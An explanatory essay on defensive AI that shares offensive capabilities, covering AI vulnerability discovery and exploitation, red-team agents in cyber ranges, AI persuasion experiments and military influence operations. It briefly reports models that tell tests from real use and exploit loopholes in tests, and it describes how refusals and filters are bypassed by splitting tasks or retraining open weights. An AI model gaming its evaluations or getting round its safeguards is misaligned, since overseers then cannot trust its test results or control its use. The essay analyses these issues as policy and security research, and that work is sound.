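# Defensive AI That Adopts the Capabilities It Is Meant to Counter

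## What it means for a defense to adopt an offensive capability

People use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into computer systems and to sway public opinion, and other people use it to stop them. Some of these defenses depend on the same ability as the attack. Making a lock or a backup copy doesn't give anyone the means to attack, but whoever builds one of these defenses has also built, or come close to building, the thing it is meant to stop.

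In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic gave Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and several dozen other organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could find and fix security flaws in the software they maintain. According to Anthropic's announcement of the program, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could also work out ways to exploit the flaws it found.

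Another system argues with people who believe conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence and rate their belief from 0 to 100. They gave these answers to the language model GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" each person against the theory. After three rounds of messages, the participants rated their belief again, as did a control group who had talked with the model about something else. The journal *Science* has since raised concerns about the article's data in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* (Phelan), which lists inconsistent screening of participants and a code-merging error. Neither problem affects how the chatbot worked.

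A tool that finds flaws in a bank's computers so that engineers can fix them could also help an attacker break in, and a model that can argue against a conspiracy theory may be able to argue for one.

### From flaw to exploit to patch

Most mistakes in programs do no worse than annoy the user. A mistake is a vulnerability if someone could use it to break the software's security, for example to read private files or take control of the machine. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

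An attacker who knows about a vulnerability still has to work out how to reach it from outside and how to get something useful from it, and a single vulnerability may not be enough. In Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview had to combine several to get from an ordinary user's access to complete control. An exploit is what this work produces, a functioning way to use a vulnerability to break in or cause harm.

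A defender who finds the same flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers. Defenders often build an exploit too, to prove that the flaw is real and later to test the repair. The maintainers then write and publish a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. The exploit keeps working on each machine that runs the software until someone installs the patch there.

This is why finders usually keep the details to themselves until a fix exists. For the vulnerabilities that were still open in April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the details but lets the company prove later that it had them. The worst case for a defender is a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers are already using when it becomes public. (Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about.)

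### Three ways to depend on offense

The simplest form of dependence is a shared skill, such as finding flaws, which both attackers and defenders have to do. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, adds penetration, which is a main goal of attackers and a routine test for defenders. But Lohn thinks it is easy to overstate the likeness. Asking users for a second proof of identity at login and rewriting code to remove its vulnerabilities are purely defensive, while planting a vulnerability in someone else's code or weakening their encryption is purely offensive. Lohn thinks AI will do little to change which tasks the two sides share, since a task is the same whether a person or a machine performs it. But AI may change how much of security work those shared tasks make up.

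Defense and offense differ less in persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued against the theory or one that argued for it. The two models were identical except for their instructions. In one experiment, the researchers also required the model to use only accurate claims, to test whether this truth constraint would limit one side more than the other.

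A defender may also need an attacker to practice on. Companies have long paid people to try to break into their systems. A red agent is an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) that plays this attacker and looks for weaknesses; a blue agent detects and repairs them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes confining the red agent to a cyber range, a replica of real systems with no route to the public internet. A log would record every tool call in a form that shows tampering. The agent would find and confirm vulnerabilities there, and its records would be used to produce suggested patches and regression tests, which check that an old flaw has not come back. The records would also help train separate agents limited to detection, diagnosis and repair, which would be the only agents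 to leave the range.

The idea predates current models. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a model that could write a whole news article from a headline, to study how to recognize such articles. Grover itself proved to be the best detector of its output. They concluded that strong generators should be public so that others could build better detectors, and planned to release Grover. Zhuo and colleagues would instead keep the attacker confined and release only what defenders learn from it.

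The remaining possibility is for defenders to use the attacker's method on the attacker's audience. An influence operation is an organized, often covert effort to change what a target audience believes or does. If machines write its messages, defenders may want machines to write the replies. This would automate counter-messaging, the use of messages to answer or weaken propaganda, false claims or extremist appeals. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a study that comes close to this. The ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, supported work on a chatbot that answers such theories with facts, although the chatbot talked with individual people and did not face an automated campaign. The counterpart in cyber security is defending forward, in which the defender breaks into the attacker's own network to disrupt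 an attack. Lohn remarks that this makes defense look even more like offense.

The three forms differ in how much control they allow. Defenders can keep a sparring partner isolated, because they need only what they learn from it. Counter-messaging has to reach the public to work. A shared skill goes wherever the defender does, so a company that gives a hospital's security staff a tool for finding flaws has also given them a tool that an attacker would want. One product can take two forms. The conspiracy chatbot draws on a skill that propagandists share, and it becomes an answer in kind when someone uses it against propaganda.

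### The terms of the dispute

A technology is dual-use if it serves both protective and harmful ends. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) gives the example of pattern recognition, which can detect suspicious behavior on a network or help someone design an attack that goes unnoticed. The paper defines offensive and defensive AI by application, as systems "designed or utilized" to attack or to protect, so the same model can fall under both definitions.

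Dual-use drift occurs when a capability built for defense comes to be used for offense, through a change of purpose, a leak, copying or loss of control. For example, a thief could copy a security firm's flaw-finding model and use it for break-ins. Developers try to prevent harmful use with training, filters and access rules that block harmful requests or make the model refuse them. These safeguards do little for an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded, because the developer cannot control how people use it on their own computers, and a user with modest skill can retrain it to stop refusing.

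The offense-defense balance compares how much attackers must spend to succeed with how much defenders must spend to stop them. Under an old rule of thumb for land warfare, an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender, so attacking costs more. Lohn traces the theory to political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 work on conflict between states, and notes that people now use the term for several different measures, including the likelihood of war, the damage done and the leverage that a threat provides. These measures don't always change together. Cheap cyber tools, for example, might give a small state more influence over a large one while making an actual attack less likely. For a tool that both sides can buy, cost is the most informative measure because it shows which side gets more for the same spending.

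Distinguishability is whether an outsider can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one. A second login check is clearly defensive. But when someone breaks into a government network, the victim cannot easily tell whether the intruder means to spy, prepare for destruction or disable a threat. Lohn adds that the intruder may not have decided.

When defensive capabilities are hard to tell from offensive ones, this worsens the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they arm in turn. Suppose a country builds an AI system to find flaws in its own power grid's software. Its neighbor, whose grid runs on similar software, sees that the system could find a way into both grids and starts to build one too, even if neither government wants to attack.

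Safety assurance is evidence, checkable by outsiders, that a system or program will not cause a stated harm. The logs of a cyber range could be part of it if an independent auditor could read them and they showed, for example, that the red agent had never reached a live network. Tests before a model's release could also provide evidence, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable pre-release testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer's account of its own intentions differs from such evidence, and how much weight it should carry is disputed.

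### Three views

Zhuo and colleagues argue that attacks by AI agents are inevitable and that safeguards will not stop an adversary who controls the model. They conclude that defenders must master offensive AI in controlled settings before adversaries do. Corsi and colleagues take a second view, that whether a technology is offensive or defensive depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, not on the technology itself, so calling a system defensive does not change what its makers have built. A third view is that access and design can make a shared capability favor defense. Anthropic hopes to give defenders "a durable advantage" through differential access, which gives vetted defenders earlier or fuller use than others. A truth constraint is an attempt to do the same by design.

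These positions overlap. Zhuo and colleagues also want restricted release, and Corsi and colleagues treat access and safeguards as things that push a system one way or the other. The disagreement is over how much such measures can achieve, and it comes down to questions that evidence can at least partly answer:

- Can defenders get enough protection from work that attackers have no use for, such as safer programming languages and stricter logins, or do they need the offensive capability as well?
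- When both sides have the capability, which of them gains more? The answer may differ between cyber security, where a patch can close a flaw for good, and persuasion, where nothing comparable exists.
- Does the capability stay with the people who built it, and do they keep using it for the purpose they gave?
- Do military programs that begin as defense remain defensive, and what do rival states take them for?
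- Does a developer's defensive purpose tell outsiders anything about whether its system is safe?

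## The case that defenders must build offensive AI

Zhuo and colleagues argue that sophisticated exploits are expensive because building one takes an expert and a lot of manual work. The attackers who stole personal data from the credit bureau Equifax, for example, needed months. Attackers could spend that effort on a few valuable targets, or run a ready-made tool against thousands of machines and get into those with the right flaw. A small firm with unusual software was fairly safe from both, because it wasn't worth an expert's time and the ready-made tools didn't work on its software. Zhuo and colleagues think AI agents will remove this protection, and that defenders will need their own agents that can attack.

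### When an attack pays

The attacker they have in mind is a criminal who wants money, knows the technology and is short of staff. Such a person doesn't care which victims pay, only how much they bring in altogether. An attack is worth trying when

p × V > c

where p is the chance that it succeeds, V is what the attacker gains from a success, and c is the cost of the attempt. (Zhuo and colleagues put this in words, without the formula.) The attacker breaks even at a success rate of c/V.

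In a hypothetical case, a dental clinic's records would bring a thief $2,000, but an expert would charge $10,000 to break into the clinic's custom booking system. The attack would lose money even if it were certain to work. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $20, the thief breaks even at a success rate of 1 percent. At 3 percent, attacking 1,000 such clinics would cost $20,000 and bring in $60,000. Zhuo and colleagues think an agent's errors and false leads will hardly hold attackers back, because failed attempts cost so little.

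By the same arithmetic, if each attempt costs the thief $20, the clinic has to push the thief's chance of success below 1 percent to stop being worth attacking. If the cost falls to $2, the clinic has to push that chance below 0.1 percent, although nothing about the clinic has changed.

Studying a program and building an exploit for it takes the same work whether the program has ten customers or ten million, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to reduce this work too, which would expose niche web services, embedded devices and other software that few people maintain. An attacker who breaks into one of these may then be able to reach more important systems connected to it.

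Agents could also raise V. Ransomware attackers, who lock a victim's files until the victim pays, treat all victims much alike because working out what is most valuable in each victim's files used to take too long. An agent could read the files and work this out quickly.

All of this concerns crime for profit. The formula applies poorly to a government that wants to get into one particular ministry, because that government will pay for experts anyway.

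### Why safeguards are not enough

Zhuo and colleagues review the safeguards that AI developers use and find a gap in each. Developers can remove hacking material from the training data, but attacking unfamiliar software depends on reasoning about code, which a model that can write software can do. They can train the model to refuse, but users can disguise their purpose. Filters that check one message at a time miss harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps. Some researchers try to suppress dangerous behavior by altering the model's internal workings, but the effect may not carry over to new situations or long tasks.

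Above all, none of these measures binds someone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot update that copy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) partly supports this in its assessment of the threat up to 2027. It expected only highly capable states to benefit fully from AI in advanced operations, and thought it almost certain that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

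Zhuo and colleagues accept that safeguards may slow misuse for a while, but they argue that a hospital can't rely on a restriction its attacker can switch off.

### What they want defenders to build

If attacks are coming anyway, defenders need to know what they will look like. Existing tools can scan code and list its flaws, but they are poor at predicting which ones an attacker would choose and what the attacker would do next. Human penetration testers can find that out, but there aren't enough of them to test everyone. An offensive agent could do the same job on thousands of systems. Zhuo and colleagues make three proposals for developing such agents.

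**Benchmarks.** Defenders first need to measure what offensive agents can do. When the paper came out in February 2026, the best agents scored 78.8 percent on a standard test of ordinary bug fixing but only 28.9 percent on CyberGym, where the agent must find an input that triggers a flaw somewhere in a whole software project. None of the benchmarks Zhuo and colleagues surveyed covered chaining several exploits. They want simulated networks, modeled on real attacks, that cover every stage from first contact to theft. The tests would need regular updates and careful checking, since agents sometimes pass by exploiting a fault in the test.

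Most offensive agents at the time were language models that followed a procedure written by experts and used standard hacking tools. They didn't improve with practice. Zhuo and colleagues propose training agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and gets a reward for success. Hacking suits this method because it is easy to check whether an exploit triggered the flaw.

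They called the discovery of unknown flaws by trained agents "underexplored". Capabilities then advanced quickly. In April, Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in his speech to CYBERUK 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities on its own in testing.

Developers would keep offensive agents in cyber ranges and release only what defenders learn from them. They would also test each version of an agent and assign it to a tier that determines where it may run.

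This last proposal fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Zhuo and colleagues reject access controls as a solution partly because restricted models can leak, or others can copy them. The agent in the range is also a restricted model, and anyone who stole it would have an AI agent ready to carry out attacks. A range with no route to the internet should be harder to steal from than a commercial service with many users, but they offer no evidence of how much harder. They concede that keeping expert-level hacking ability in responsible hands would be "a significant challenge".

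### How well the premises hold up

The paper argues for a position and reports no experiments of its own, so its case depends on how well other work supports its premises.

The claim about labor is largely a matter of record, but fast, automated attacks are not new. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), which argues against fighting AI with AI, points out that attacks were spreading without human help long before AI agents existed. In 2017, the ransomware program WannaCry spread from computer to computer and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million machines, although a kill switch kept it from encrypting most of them. If Zhuo and colleagues are right, the new element is that an automated attack can adapt to each victim.

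There is good evidence that AI can do some of the expert's work. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) report that in June 2025 the AI company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report flaws to companies. They also expect attackers to gain the advantage unless new kinds of AI-assisted defense appear. That is a weaker conclusion than Zhuo's, since a defense can use AI without being able to attack.

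The claim that criminals will widely adopt such agents is a forecast. Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that a break-in requires stealth and discipline, and that attackers may not trust unpredictable tools. They reply that phishing kits were also unreliable at first but spread because they were cheap, and that agents can change the economics without replacing people entirely. In July 2026 the NCSC said it had "not yet seen fully autonomous attacks" that ran from start to finish on real systems, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge*. By December it had published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. That title refers to what AI can do rather than how many criminals use it. But it makes another objection that Zhuo and colleagues discuss, that AI progress might stall,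 look weaker than it did in February.

The remaining premises are assumptions. One is that a trained agent will attack as real attackers do. Zhuo and colleagues say that detailed records of complex attacks are hard to get, partly because releasing them raises ethical problems, and that attackers change their methods in ways existing models may not handle. An agent that has practiced on last year's attacks might not prepare defenders for newer ones. Zhuo and colleagues also assume that the lessons will transfer to agents that can only defend. They leave aside systems that use AI to improve ordinary software security, so they never compare their remedy with the most obvious alternative. Even if attacks by AI agents are inevitable, it doesn't follow that building offensive AI is the best way to spend a defender's money.

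### Cyber Shield

British policy has taken up much of this reasoning. In the same April speech, Jarvis said, "We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy", and asked the leading AI companies to help build national defenses that would find and deal with vulnerabilities autonomously. He didn't think the government could protect critical infrastructure by buying ready-made products.

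The NCSC set out the plan, called Cyber Shield, in July. Red and blue agents would work in pairs, controlled by the organizations that own the systems, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Agents in different organizations would also warn one another of threats. Parts of the plan, such as automated scanning of British networks, already exist, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC said that some functions would need significant progress in research, and it gave no timetable.

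Funding followed in October, with £60 million for the Shield and £70 million for a new center that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Stan (2026) noted in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the announcement left out when the tools would go into use and how far they would act without human oversight.

Cyber Shield is riskier than the paper's proposal in one respect, because the British plan has red agents operating across critical infrastructure, where a mistake could interrupt a service that people depend on. Zhuo and colleagues would confine the red agent to a replica, so a mistake would only waste some computing time.

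Security practitioners welcomed the idea but doubted it would work as described. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* quotes Michael Jepson, head of penetration testing at the security firm CybaVerse, who commonly finds weak passwords, poorly enforced login checks and badly configured systems. He said most organizations breached today are "failing to get the basics right", and that sophisticated AI attacks have little to do with it. Kevin Marriott of the security firm Immersive asked whether anyone would act on what the agents found. Michael Adjei of Illumio, another security firm, said old equipment and slow patching would keep defense from running at machine speed, whatever the agents could do. Dave Chismon of the NCSC itself has since written, in *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can.

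SecurityWeek answers Jepson that solutions to today's problems already exist, even if organizations haven't fully applied them, while the Shield is for future attacks that have no solution yet. This answer is fair but incomplete. An agent that costs almost nothing to run can try weak passwords at thousands of small firms, so the economics that worry Zhuo and colleagues also make basic defenses more urgent, and firms can improve their passwords without anyone building offensive AI.

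The doubts about follow-through are harder to answer. A red agent helps only if someone can fix what it finds, and an organization that already has more known flaws than it can patch gains little from a longer list. For them, the plan depends on blue agents repairing flaws autonomously, a capability that the NCSC says does not yet exist.

### The same argument for influence operations

Influence work is also short of people to study audiences, write messages that suit them and check whether the messages had any effect. *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025), a study by the American research organization RAND, concludes that the US military needs generative AI for this work "to effectively compete and counter adversaries". A Pentagon irregular-warfare office commissioned the study, according to The Sociable's *Pentagon looks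 to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025).

RAND's researchers interviewed experts and held a workshop on what the military's influence staff needed. They cite two foreign campaigns as examples of the threat. In DoppelGänger, a Russian firm used generative AI and copies of real news sites to spread pro-Russian stories. In Spamouflage, a Chinese group ran nearly 5,000 fake accounts that posed as American voters. American influence staff can already write messages, analyze audiences and counter hostile narratives, and RAND expects AI to let them do more of this work, faster and better. RAND recommends that the armed services and US Special Operations Command prioritize acquiring the technology, and that the Pentagon train people to use it and set guidelines for its output.

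The brief repeatedly calls generative AI "a tool, not the answer", and it lists false output, expensive hardware and poorly trained users among the risks. But RAND still considers the technology critical both for defending against hostile campaigns and for mounting campaigns "where appropriate". Zhuo and colleagues want to keep their attacker away from the outside world, whereas the influence staff RAND describes would use generative AI on real audiences.

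William Marcellino, a behavioral scientist at RAND, makes the argument from scale. Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues' *The Rise of Generative AI* (2023) warned of AI-driven manipulation of social media and dealt with Chinese astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. In The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025), an article about a Special Operations Command document that sought AI tools for influence operations, Marcellino said that China and Russia were already running AI-enabled campaigns at scale and that "countering those campaigns likely requires AI at-scale responses."

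If machines produce hostile messages faster than any staff can read them, people working by hand will fall behind, but it is less clear that defenders must respond with more messages. Software that detects fake accounts so that platforms can remove them also works at scale, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone. A large campaign also doesn't always need a large response. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told The Intercept that Russia's AI program for influence operations "is not very good" and that AI tends to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective". He was describing the models of August 2025, so his remark is a weak guide to what current ones can do.

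Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, rejected the description of these tools as a mere countermeasure. She said a military that has them could use them "precisely in the same way that adversaries do".

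## The case that a defensive label does not change what is built

Khlaaf's objection applies to more than military propaganda. In The Intercept, Khlaaf called offensive and defensive uses of generative AI "two sides of the same coin". Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. A capability works the same way whoever uses it.
2. Whether a use counts as defense depends on the user, the rules the user follows and the institution that enforces them.
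3. Users, rules and institutions can all change while the system stays the same.
4. So the word "defensive" describes what someone intends to do with a system. It doesn't describe a property of the system.

This argument applies even to developers acting in good faith, since a developer who wants to protect hospitals may still build a system that could attack one.

Khlaaf was responding to a list of technology that Special Operations Command wanted, including software that would read what people post online, reply in line with the command's aims and "suppress dissenting arguments". The Intercept points out that this closely matches what GoLaxy, a Chinese influence system, reportedly does. Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, answered that humans oversee its AI, that its online influence work follows US law and policy, and that it doesn't target the American public. If so, the command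 and GoLaxy's owners follow different rules, but the American software would work just as well under other rules.

The persuasion experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues offer an even simpler case, since their two chatbots differed only in their instructions.

Corsi and colleagues call advanced AI "generally agnostic" between offense and defense, with some notable exceptions. They still think offensive uses are often easier to develop, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. They also allow that one system may favor attackers in one field and defenders in another.

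They also say that a system's orientation depends partly on how people develop it, which leaves a gap in the argument. A developer with a defensive purpose might leave the offensive ability out from the start, as makers of login checks do without trying. If AI developers could too, the label would describe the system after all. So the argument also needs the technical premise that a model can't become good at the defensive work without becoming good at the attack.

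### Offensive skill from general training

The best-known support for that premise comes from Anthropic. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to find and exploit flaws. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

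The researchers compared Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had described only a month before as far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. They took flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, all since repaired, and had each model try to turn them into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

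For a while, Anthropic had a model whose abilities suited defenders better than attackers. Nobody had designed it that way, and the next model's abilities no longer favored defenders.

The Firefox test measures how much the skill grew but doesn't show where it came from. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) doubted that a research breakthrough or larger-scale pretraining was the main cause and guessed, from outside the company, that Anthropic had used reinforcement learning more deliberately than before. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) repeats Anthropic's account but cites Anthropic for it, so it adds no independent support.

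An experiment by the Chinese company Moonshot AI is more informative because it changed the training and measured the result. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities kept rising as it scaled up training. It traced the rise to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks the model practiced. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested versions trained with and without the security material on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81 percent for the version trained without it.

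Filtering out the security material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks, but reversed only about a sixth of its gain over the previous model, Kimi K3. K3 had solved 33.3 percent of tasks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and the unfiltered version scored 57.2 points higher. A sixth is only a rough estimate of how much of that gain came from security data, because the filter may have missed some material and K3 had been through less training of every kind.

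Maier's conclusion that offensive capability emerges from general training data is slightly too strong, since Moonshot had included security tasks in the training, whatever it meant them for. But most of the ability remained without them. The filtered model was also still very good at programming, scoring 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot could remove some hacking skill and keep the coding skill, but removing the rest would probably have removed a good deal of the coding skill too.

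While training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview at security work, but it was also less capable in general, so comparing them doesn't show how much of that gap came from the experiment.

The technical premise is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can separate the skills at all. For code, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that developers can remove some of the offensive skill but can't easily remove most of it. No such experiment is needed for persuasion, because the conspiracy chatbot was already a general-purpose model.

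### What remains of "defensive AI"

A virus scanner and a virus are different programs. But if AI models gain offensive skill as they gain general skill, a "defensive AI" may be a general model with particular instructions, filters and users rather than a separate kind of system.

AI companies already sell defensive tools that are general models with fewer restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cyber security and a few other subjects and pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for the defenders. OpenAI did something similar in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes as more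 permissive for vetted users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduces a successor.

In both cases the defenders' version refuses less. This makes sense because security engineers routinely need to ask about exploits, but it also means that a thief choosing between Fable and Mythos would take the one meant for defense.

The weak boundary is also a problem for Zhuo and colleagues' plan to release only the agents that detect, diagnose and repair. If whatever makes a model better at patching also makes it better at exploiting, a very good repair agent may be able to attack, even if its developers never showed it an attack. The tools and permissions its operators give it would then set its limits. Releasing such an agent would still be safer than releasing the red agent, but by less than the plan assumes.

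A law that covered only "offensive AI" would miss general models, even though a company can acquire an offensive capability just by trying to build a model that is better at programming. British and American government testers had one general model, Kimi K3, attack a simulated corporate network in a 32-step exercise. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. According to NIST, the US standards institute, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

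### Rohlf's reply

In *The definition of cyber "defense"* (2025), security researcher Chris Rohlf argues that discussions of AI governance define "defenders" too narrowly, as the people who monitor running systems and respond to break-ins. This leaves out the engineers who design and write software and look for flaws before anyone uses it. Rohlf says that policymakers who forget about these engineers fail to distinguish the tools they need from tools for offensive operations, and call both "dual use". Restricting all of these tools could slow down security teams "while doing nothing to prevent offensive uses".

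Suppose a company checks every change to its payroll software with an AI tool that looks for flaws. When the tool finds one, an engineer fixes it before release. Customers never receive the flawed version, so no attacker can exploit it and nobody has to install a patch. A tool for moving through a stranger's network unnoticed would not help with any of this. Both tools are dual-use, but that term leaves out most of what a regulator would want to know.

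In an earlier essay, *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, Rohlf (2024) called language models dual-use "depending on the actors intent" and accepted that attackers could also use them to find unknown flaws. That comes close to conceding the second premise. Rohlf expects defenders to gain more than attackers from this ability, and objects to rules that treat every use of it alike. Someone could accept all of this and still agree that the defensive label describes an intention.

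In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe, who credits Rohlf with shaping his view, recalls similar fears about earlier security tools. His examples are Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits; Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools; and fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program random input until it crashes. Saxe says the argument that such tools benefit defenders won each time because it was correct. Carlini and colleagues also cite fuzzing, and add that fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, before becoming a standard part of defense. If these precedents hold, they are a reason to let people have the tools, but they don't show that defensive tools differ from offensive ones, since attackers and defenders used the same fuzzers.

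Rohlf's distinction works best for narrow tools. The payroll company's checker may need access to unfinished code, which outsiders don't have. Attackers can run a similar checker on open-source software as soon as it is published, but the developers can run theirs first. A list of flaws is also only part of what an attacker needs for a break-in. Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that using new exploits against real targets takes much more skill and infrastructure than expanding a phishing business with AI.

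The distinction is harder to apply to general agents. When Rohlf wrote about it in February 2025, finding flaws in source code and attacking a live network could still seem like jobs for different products. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview could do both. Mosk cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, though with nobody defending it. Anthropic engineers with no security training had also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning, which weakens Saxe's point about skill. They still had no victim in mind and no infrastructure for using the exploit against one.

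When a model can be used for both defense and attack, a regulator can't classify the model itself as defensive or offensive and has to judge individual requests instead. Even a request can be ambiguous. Anthropic notes that the same queries can be beneficial when they come from a security professional and dangerous when they come from a malicious actor.

China has drafted export controls that do sort by type of tool. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that they would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, but only restrict AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. This is close to what Rohlf asks for, and it should work for specialized products. A program that only produces malware is presumably one of the exceptions Corsi and colleagues had in mind. But a general model that can find flaws, write exploits and repair code doesn't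 fit neatly into either category.

### What the label can still do

A label that describes an intention can still affect what people do with a system, if someone enforces it. A Project Glasswing participant who ran Mythos Preview against a competitor's network would have broken the terms, and Anthropic could have ended their access.

Enforcing rules like this requires a way to detect violations. For Mythos 5, Fable 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic keeps a record of all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

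The label can also limit who can use the model. Axios reports that OpenAI has moved from restricting what its models can do toward verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after identity checks. Glasswing was more selective. It began with a dozen launch partners, all based in the United States, and more than 40 other organizations, and in June it added about 150 in more than 15 countries. Mosk notes that Chinese and Russian companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky could never join, and that independent researchers who earn bounties by reporting flaws had no access either. These companies and researchers also protect their own software or help others protect theirs, so Anthropic separated the defenders it trusted from everyone else, including many other defenders.

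A stated purpose can create liability too. If a contract allows a tool only for testing the customer's own systems, and the customer breaks into someone else's, the supplier can sue for breach of contract, and the customer will find it hard to claim it misunderstood the terms. A supplier who knew about the break-in and kept providing the service would also face greater liability. This liability matters only if an injured party can find out what happened and sue, which is much less likely with a secret government program.

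All of these controls depend on the provider, which can change them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public two months after it had restricted the same class of model to selected organizations. It broke no promise, because it had said in advance that it hoped to do this once its safeguards were strong enough, but the release is still an example of the third premise, that access rules can change. The controls also disappear if someone steals the model and runs a copy.

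Moonshot couldn't use most of them because it was about to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. It said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so it had to act during training. This protective purpose did change what the company built, although the model could still exploit the flaw in about four in five test tasks.

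## The case that access and design can favor defenders

Moonshot could have published a model that was better at hacking, but it chose not to. People who hold the third view accept that a model that finds flaws can help both attackers and defenders, but they think choices like this can determine which side benefits more. Decisions about who gets the model, when they get it and what it will do for them could give defenders an advantage that the capability alone doesn't.

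### Putting defense first

The idea is much older than AI. Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period, may have been among the first to try it. They urged rulers not to attack other states, and they developed methods of defensive warfare and spread them to cities under attack, hoping to make conquest impractical.

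The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the modern version of this idea differential technological development. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) claimed that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can still affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

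A model that finds software flaws is a harder case than a vaccine because it helps attackers directly. Bostrom considered developments that advance offense and defense equally "neutral from a security perspective", unless responsible countries make them and extend their lead over potential enemies. By this reasoning, security is a reason to speed up a dual-use capability only if it helps defenders more than attackers or if responsible actors get it first.

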